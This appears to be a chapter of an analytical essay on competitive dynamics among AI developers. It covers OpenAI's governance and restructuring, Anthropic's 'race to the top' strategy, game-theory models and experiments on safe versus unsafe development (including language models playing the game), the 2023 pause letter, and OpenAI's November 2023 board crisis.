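Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out how OpenAI now intends to operate. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new principles with the Charter and found that they don't mention stepping aside for another project. Altman does write that OpenAI expects to work at some point with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the Charter's promise to step aside, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

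### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit and was afraid that becoming an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up its mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier Altman had been considering a limit of 50 times.

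The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign a statement that the Charter came first, even if it cost them their whole investment. The draft also repeated the idea behind the assist clause, saying that OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

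OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was unusual, but it did little to reduce the ordinary pressure to make money. An investor who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, and until then had the same reasons as any other investor to want faster growth. The main protection was the board's control of the company. The directors used that control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

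In 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the conversion followed months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general, and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion.

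Under the legal terms of the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit can still put safety first. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring on behalf of the public, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can stop the release of a model. The company must also consider only the mission when it makes decisions about safety and security. The group warned after the restructuring that how OpenAI used these powers could matter more than the legal terms.

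OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. The shorter statement does not prove that OpenAI's priorities changed, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

Musk, who had founded a rival, xAI, in 2023, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity". The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had missed the time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Engadget's *The jury in the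 OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely", so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist notes that a separate antitrust question remained open.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, believing it would be more careful than the developers already in the race.

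Amodei (2026) explains Anthropic's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and protect their systems, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Since several organisations can build powerful AI, a company that only made its own models safe would leave most of the risk in place. Anthropic would therefore also try to influence the others by publishing safety techniques they could adopt, giving the public detailed analyses of the risks and adopting responsible practices that rivals would feel pressure to match. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

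The pressure comes largely through hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work, so developers plausibly pay attention to what they want.

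This argument answers the example of the two founders, in which each new company only adds to the risk. If rivals copied enough good practice to cancel more than a third of the 5 points that each newcomer adds, the risk with both founders in the race would fall below 30 percent, and both would have been right to enter. The argument holds even if Anthropic does not win, provided that it influences the other companies enough.

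Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up the field, so readers can't weigh that acceleration against the practices the company has spread.

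Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top on safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practice far from adequate. If every developer rose to Anthropic's standard but reached superintelligence sooner, the world could still be in more danger. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could then get part of the benefit from second place while speeding up development less.

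Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but doubts that it always sends an accurate signal. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think the company wants to hear about, and its rivals may then overestimate how much researchers care about that practice.

Competition for staff is likely to spread some safety practices more than others. A rival can publish a risk report or hire more safety researchers without falling far behind. Delaying a model for six months is much harder to copy, because the rival may lose customers to a company that doesn't delay. Competition for staff could therefore improve many safety practices but do little to slow the race, which Anthropic's own presence at the frontier speeds up.

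### More companies, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of developers affects the risk of catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. The first firm to reach AGI gains an enormous amount, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

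When more firms compete, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. If the same money and staff are spread over five firms instead of two, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, that every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A loser can expect −0.4 × 20 = −8, since it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, presents this as a reason why AI executives might warn about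 the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a common rule would ease the pressure to keep up with rivals.

The number of firms also determines whether extra money makes the race safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, enough of the extra money can go to safety to lower the risk, but when there are many, the extra money raises it. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

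The result about the number of firms assumes a fixed pool of resources, which fits some of the history better than the rest. OpenAI and DeepMind were bidding for the same few researchers in 2015, so a new lab split an existing pool of talent. But OpenAI and Anthropic also attracted a lot of money that might not otherwise have gone into AI research, so their founding probably sped up development more than the split alone would have. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms in this model also choose only once, so they cannot slow down later in response to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety due to competition as a familiar mechanism, but the size of the effect is harder to determine.

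A more careful entrant could sometimes reverse the result. If one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they have less fear of being beaten and should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could have the same effect. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* mentions that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors claim only that such measures help in some environments.

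The important condition is that rivals believe the entrant will stay slow. OpenAI began with a nonprofit board, but within two years its founders were seeking an overwhelming advantage in hardware. In 2018 it promised to step aside for a safer project but kept the power to decide when the promise applied. Anthropic's strategy works best when it is ahead, so its competitors have little reason to expect it to stay slow. Neither company gave Google the kind of assurance that would lead a rival in the model to slow down. Whether the world would be safer if they had never entered also depends on how carefully Google would have worked without them, which nobody can observe.

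## Repeated races: theory from 2019 and experiments from 2026

AI developers release new models every few months, see some of what their rivals do, and can change how careful they are before the next release. But in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each team chooses only once. When the same companies compete repeatedly, each can respond to a rival's racing by racing too, and the prospect of that response gives each a reason to hold back.

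In an example prisoner's dilemma, two developers get 3 each if both pace and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. After every round, there is an even chance of another. A developer can race every time, or it can reciprocate, which here means pacing until the rival races and racing from then on. The table shows a developer's expected total from each plan.

| | Rival reciprocates | Rival always races |
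|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | 6 | 1 |
| Always race | 5 | 2 |

Two reciprocating developers get 3 a round for an expected two rounds, an expected total of 6. A developer that races against a reciprocating rival gets 4 once and then 1 a round, an expected total of 5. Racing is no longer the best response to every choice the rival could make, so repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A developer does better to start by pacing if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will reciprocate.

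With these payoffs, joint pacing can last only if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If it takes two rounds to notice that a rival is racing, the required chance rises to about 58 percent. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has no reason to fear retaliation in later rounds. Askell and colleagues similarly say that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. They also consider a race in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, so retaliation would remain possible. Economists have found that such contests tend to leave one company far ahead, which would ease the pressure on it to cut corners.

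### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. They count companies as cooperating if all of them maintain an acceptable level of safety work, even if they compete in every other way. One condition is trust, and each of the other four changes one number in the prisoner's dilemma. The last column below shows how sure a developer would have to be of its rival before pacing if that number improved by half a point and the chance of another round stayed at one half.

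| Condition | What it means | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to cooperate | 50% |
| Shared upside | Joint pacing pays more (3.5 instead of 3) | 33% |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone costs less (0.5 instead of 0) | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays less (3.5 instead of 4) | 40% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worse (0.5 instead of 1) | 25% |

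The payoffs are invented, so the table can't show which condition matters most for real companies.

Trust has been scarce even inside companies, as the dispute between OpenAI's founders over control showed. Published safety research, such as Anthropic's techniques, is an example of shared upside because every developer can use it. Exposure is high in the market for researchers, where a developer that stopped work for six months could lose staff to offers like those OpenAI feared from DeepMind when OpenAI launched.

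Regulation can reduce the advantage of racing alone. In 2018 Microsoft called for a law requiring companies to invest in safeguards against misuse of facial recognition. Under such a law, a less careful competitor could not gain by omitting them. The advantage is also small in markets where latecomers do well because they can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that coming late is often better than coming first, and admit that their own analysis assumes at least a moderate reward for being first.

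Brockman warned of the extreme case of a shared downside, a race that kills the winner too. A milder case would be an accident at one company that brings burdensome regulation for all of them. But a worse downside stops helping cooperation once a developer fears joint racing more than losing, because its threat to race in return is then no longer credible.

To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that meet safety standards.

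### A race with a finishing line

In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts model a race in which two developers choose Safe or Unsafe development in each of a series of rounds. Safe development costs extra money, and Unsafe development is faster by a factor of *s*. In the main example *s* is 1.5, so a developer that always plays Unsafe finishes in two-thirds of the time a Safe one needs. Each round brings some income from products, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, which the developers share if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe also runs a risk, *r*, of a setback that wipes out all its own earnings, and one that plays Unsafe in half the rounds runs half that risk.

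The model has three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe ignore the rival, while Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's move from the previous round. The 100 simulated players play against each other and tend to imitate those who earn more, rather than working out the best plan. This method, evolutionary game theory, shows which strategies spread and which die out.

Suppose first that the finishing line is close and the prize is far larger than the income from products. If both developers are Safe, each earns 1 unit per round. If both are Unsafe, they finish 1.5 times as fast and each earns 1.5 × (1 − *r*). An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, so it earns 3 × (1 − *r*), and the Safe developer gets almost nothing. The risk determines how these payoffs rank, and therefore which game the developers are playing.

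| Risk of setback | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.35 | 2.7 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Stag hunt | Safe |

When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all earn more if they all played Safe, but Unsafe play spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. A rule that enforces safety in this zone leaves developers better off. The lower boundary, 1 − 1/*s*, is the risk at which joint Unsafe play earns exactly 1. The upper boundary, 1 − 1/(3*s*), is the risk at which Safe and Unsafe players earn the same in a population split evenly between them. Safe play spreads without any rule when the risk is above the upper boundary.

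When the risk is below 33 percent, forcing developers to be Safe reduces social welfare in the model, which equates welfare with the developers' own average earnings. At a risk of 10 percent, it would cut those earnings by about a quarter, from 1.35 to 1. But if each setback harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, the lower boundary would fall from 33 to 17 percent, and some rules that look harmful in the model would become worthwhile.

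Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of the Safe rival's earnings, and the boundaries did not move when the prize was close. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a Safe developer that has lost the race has earned almost nothing and so has almost nothing to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, by contrast, a disaster takes away something that even the losers value.

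Copying the rival does not help when the finish is near. The Unsafe developer pulls ahead in the first round, and the copier then matches its speed but never catches up. Weak penalties do not help either. If an inspector in the model catches an Unsafe developer, the developer loses only its product income, which is trivial next to the prize. More competitors make the problem worse, because one Unsafe team is enough to beat all the Safe ones. With five teams, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent.

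If the finish is far away, income from products matters more than the prize, and copying becomes more effective. A copier is at a disadvantage only in the first of many rounds. After that, its rival gains nothing by playing Unsafe. With no inspections, copying tends to beat Unsafe play once the risk is above 25 percent, but the developers would earn more by all playing Unsafe until the risk reaches 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, they are more careful than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking.

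That conclusion depends heavily on how much of its income a Safe developer gives up for safety, which is half in their example. If it were a tenth, joint Unsafe play would earn more only at risks below 10 percent. The conclusion also depends on how close the prize is. A company that lives on sales of its current models is closer to the distant-finish case, while one whose investors are paying for AGI is closer to the near-finish case.

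### People in the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into a game for people to play. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, they recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

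In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so an average race lasted nine. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each player could see the other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

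A player who won or tied the race could then lose everything, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before they collected data. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

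### Why 60 and 90 percent looked the same

The risks the experiment compared may be part of the explanation. Suppose each player had to be either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. In a race of average length, two Safe players would each expect 59 units, which is half the prize plus 1 unit for each of nine rounds. The other totals depend on the maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Trust needed to play Safe |
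|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Safe never pays |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 3% |

Below a maximum risk of 51.5 percent, a lone Unsafe player expects more than 59, so only racing is stable. Above 92.1 percent, two Unsafe players expect less than the 5.4 either could get by switching to Safe, so only joint safety is stable. Between those thresholds, both outcomes are stable, and players may settle on either.

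The groups with 60 and 90 percent both lie in this middle region, where the theory allows two outcomes and does not predict which one players will reach. Finding the same rate of Unsafe play in both groups therefore does not contradict the theory. Comparing 40 with 95 percent would have crossed both thresholds and tested the effect of risk much more directly.

But incentives vary within the middle region. At 60 percent risk, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the other will too, while at 90 percent risk, being 3 percent sure is enough. Players who weighed the payoffs should therefore have been far more careful at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han's model makes the same prediction with four strategies, including one that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When its players respond strongly to payoffs, Unsafe play is very common at intermediate risks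 and almost disappears at high ones. In the version that best fits the data, players respond much less to payoffs and switch strategies at random more often. The null result is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that people chose their moves by calculating payoffs, but only weak evidence against the thresholds.

The 90 percent risk may also have felt less dangerous than it sounds, because it applied in full only to someone who played Unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race between players who otherwise play Safe, a single Unsafe move brings a 10 percent risk and turns a tie worth 50 into a win worth 100, so some Unsafe play was profitable even at the highest risk setting. It is harder to explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time, which left a typical winner with about an even chance of losing everything.

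The results for the group with a 10 percent maximum fit the thresholds better. That group lies in the region where only racing is stable, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. However, the researchers added this group after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences are still in the same direction but are no longer statistically significant.

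### Copying rivals and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In their fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). Chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent's Safe move, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65 percent.

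A different regression, which the researchers had planned in advance, accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play. It gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282, with a *p*-value of 0.057, which raises the 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. Some of the apparent reaction to the last move may therefore reflect how the pair had been playing all along.

The paper takes its title from the finding about falling behind, but the evidence for that finding is weaker. When both players have just been Safe, each step of lead lowers the odds of playing Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 and a *p*-value of 0.048. If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the *p*-value rises to 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead makes the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The planned tests failed, and this result only just passes the usual test in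 one of several regressions, so it should be checked with another experiment.

Theory offers some support for the pattern. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard also takes more risk than the leader, but for a different reason, since a disaster harms the laggard as much as anyone else. In the experiment, falling behind protects a player because only winners can suffer a setback. At the highest risk, the four-strategy model favours a player who starts Safe and then copies its opponent. Against an Unsafe opponent, this player stays half a step behind, never wins and keeps its small earnings.

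### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three versions of Gemini Flash.

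Most of the models also varied less in how they played than people did. The researchers grouped similar games into eleven common patterns, and human players appeared in all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, which is closer to what the theory predicts than anything the human players did.

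The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Sixty games by one model are more like sixty games by one person than like a sample of 340 people, and each model played against a copy of itself. As a group, the seven models varied widely. The study still shows that players with similar averages can behave differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was nearly useless for predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did.

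It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as fond of risk rather than cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers call all their findings exploratory, and the results are poor evidence about what people or companies would do.

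### From players to companies

The finding most likely to apply to companies is that competitors copy each other. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also do this in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the evidence does not come from their game alone. But players in their game saw every move the opponent made, labelled Safe or Unsafe. A company can see when a rival releases a model and what it publishes about testing, but little of its safety work, so companies may copy each other's speed more readily than each other's caution.

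The experiment can't show how much competition adds to the danger, because nobody played without a rival. It also leaves out harm to others, which is the main worry about AI. A shared disaster would give a player who was behind a reason to hold back that these players lacked, but it would also let a player who raced shift part of the harm onto everyone else, so leaving it out could bias the results in either direction.

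The game is relevant to only one of the three explanations for why developers race, the claim that their rivals trap them. The players had no reason to think the world would be safer if they won, so their choices are not evidence of how developers who believe this would act. Each company was a single person playing for a £2 prize, with no investors or safety team. An experiment with groups of managers, hidden safety choices and the option of signing an agreement would be more realistic. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

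The experimental results give a rough idea of what one developer could achieve by setting an example. If companies reacted as the players did, and a rival had just played Safe, a developer's visible switch from Unsafe to Safe would lower the chance of the rival playing Unsafe next from about 65 to 50 percent, or from 57 to 50 percent on the more cautious estimate.

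## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the OpenAI board, 2022–2024

Players in the laboratory races often answered a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and companies did something similar after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Google had already built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not made it generally available. Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to Grant and Metz of The New York Times, who had obtained an internal memo and an audio recording.

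Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, redirected many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety (which handles abuse and harmful content) and other departments switched to developing and releasing AI products in time for a conference in May. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted generative AI in all its biggest services within months. Pichai later said he hadn't used the phrase "code red" himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny somebody had.

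Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back. Chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hate speech, which might have damaged the company's reputation. They were also poorly suited to advertisements, which brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue. ChatGPT increased the risk that waiting would hurt the company's reputation and revenue too. By April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

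OpenAI's founders had wanted somebody other than Google to build powerful AI first. In 2022, however, Google was holding back a chatbot, and it stopped doing so because OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is some evidence that Google would have moved more slowly without OpenAI, though it doesn't show how careful Google would have been. The reporting also doesn't establish how much safety Google gave up. Moving Trust and Safety staff into product teams could mean that fewer people check a product, or that they check it earlier.

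OpenAI later came under pressure from Google. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini models were doing so well, as Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

### A request for six months

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. The institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

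The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

No leading developer announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so for a while the company may have been doing part of what the signatories asked. But he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, and he made no promise that a rival could rely on.

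Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the pause letter called for verification without explaining how it would work. Verification is the part of a coordination scheme that most needs detail. Nobody could show developers that their rivals had stopped, and only governments could have penalised those that had not. The developers' refusal to join is therefore weak evidence that they preferred racing. None of them publicly offered to pause if the others did, which is stronger evidence because a developer making that offer would have risked little if its rivals had refused.

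In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing committed them to nothing. It is good evidence that they knew about the danger, or at least wanted to be on record as taking it seriously, but it doesn't show whether they were trapped in the race or insincere, since either kind of developer could have signed.

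Musk launched xAI in July, before a six-month pause would have ended. The pause would have suited a newcomer, since it would have held back the companies ready to go beyond GPT-4 and left everyone else free to catch up. That doesn't prove Musk signed for this reason, since he had worried about AI for years and may have started xAI because nobody else had stopped. In court in 2026 he argued that keeping AI from "killing us all" meant keeping it away from people trying to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But in 2017 he had been willing to add a for-profit company to OpenAI if he controlled it. His conduct fits a belief that AI is safest in his own hands at least as well as it fits the complaint that he was trapped in a race.

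### The case against a pause

Ars Technica (2023) reported criticism of the letter almost as soon as it appeared. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that only government intervention could make every team stop, and that governments would set a terrible precedent by pausing a technology they didn't understand. Other critics thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

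OpenAI had made a different argument in the same statement that the signatories quoted. If chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, unused computing power builds up, and capabilities may jump when training resumes. Reaching AGI sooner but in smaller steps could then be safer. This matters more the longer the pause lasts. If the largest affordable training run doubled in size every six months, the first run after a six-month pause would be about twice as large as the last one before it, and the first run after a three-year pause would be 64 times as large.

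Three years later, Amodei (2026) still defended the decision not to pause, though his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slower pace. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying the risks of advanced AI in those models to studying human psychology in bacteria.

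Amodei is probably right that researchers can learn more from current models, but OpenAI already considered the earlier ones useful in 2023. When it set up a new safety team that July, it said it could "use today's models to study many of these problems empirically", and the team later published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Amodei's objection also applies only to technical research. The signatories wanted developers to spend the pause agreeing on shared safety protocols and letting outside experts audit them. That work did not require dangerous models, and Amodei's plan for 2026 begins with placing outside evaluators in each company.

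### The board's power on paper

OpenAI in 2023 is the clearest example of how pressure works inside a developer. The six directors of its nonprofit parent could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and they had a duty to the mission but none to investors. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in all, had no seat on the board.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the board could use its power well only if executives kept it informed. Helen Toner, another director, testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto reported from the trial that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

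Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting until the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent it as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

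Many of the memo's claims came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She later testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman spoke of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

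Safety came into the dispute mostly through the question of trust. One section of the memo accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. After the crisis, a law firm investigated for the new board, and OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, directors need to be able to rely on what the chief executive tells them to judge whether a model is safe to release.

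### Five days in November

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and put Murati in charge. Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and The Information reported that three senior researchers followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he later told the court the affair was "amateur city" and that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors.

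Microsoft prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. The American Bazaar reports that the company did the legal work for a new subsidiary in 24 hours. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella testified. He also wanted to keep them from going to Google or Musk's xAI.

That weekend the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, the source for this account, did not know who had approached whom. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever, a founder who took the risks of AI as seriously as anyone at the company, opposed the merger, while the other directors were much more open to it. Asked why he opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." A merger would have removed one competitor from the race,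 as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, and OpenAI's Charter had promised to assist a safety-conscious rival under certain conditions.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Her answer outraged many employees, but it follows from OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe controls the company. That control means little unless the nonprofit is willing to close the company if it makes AI more dangerous.

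On Sunday the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive. On Monday about 500 employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign. By evening 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

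The investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Nadella demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). The directors held out through Monday but gave way later that week. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

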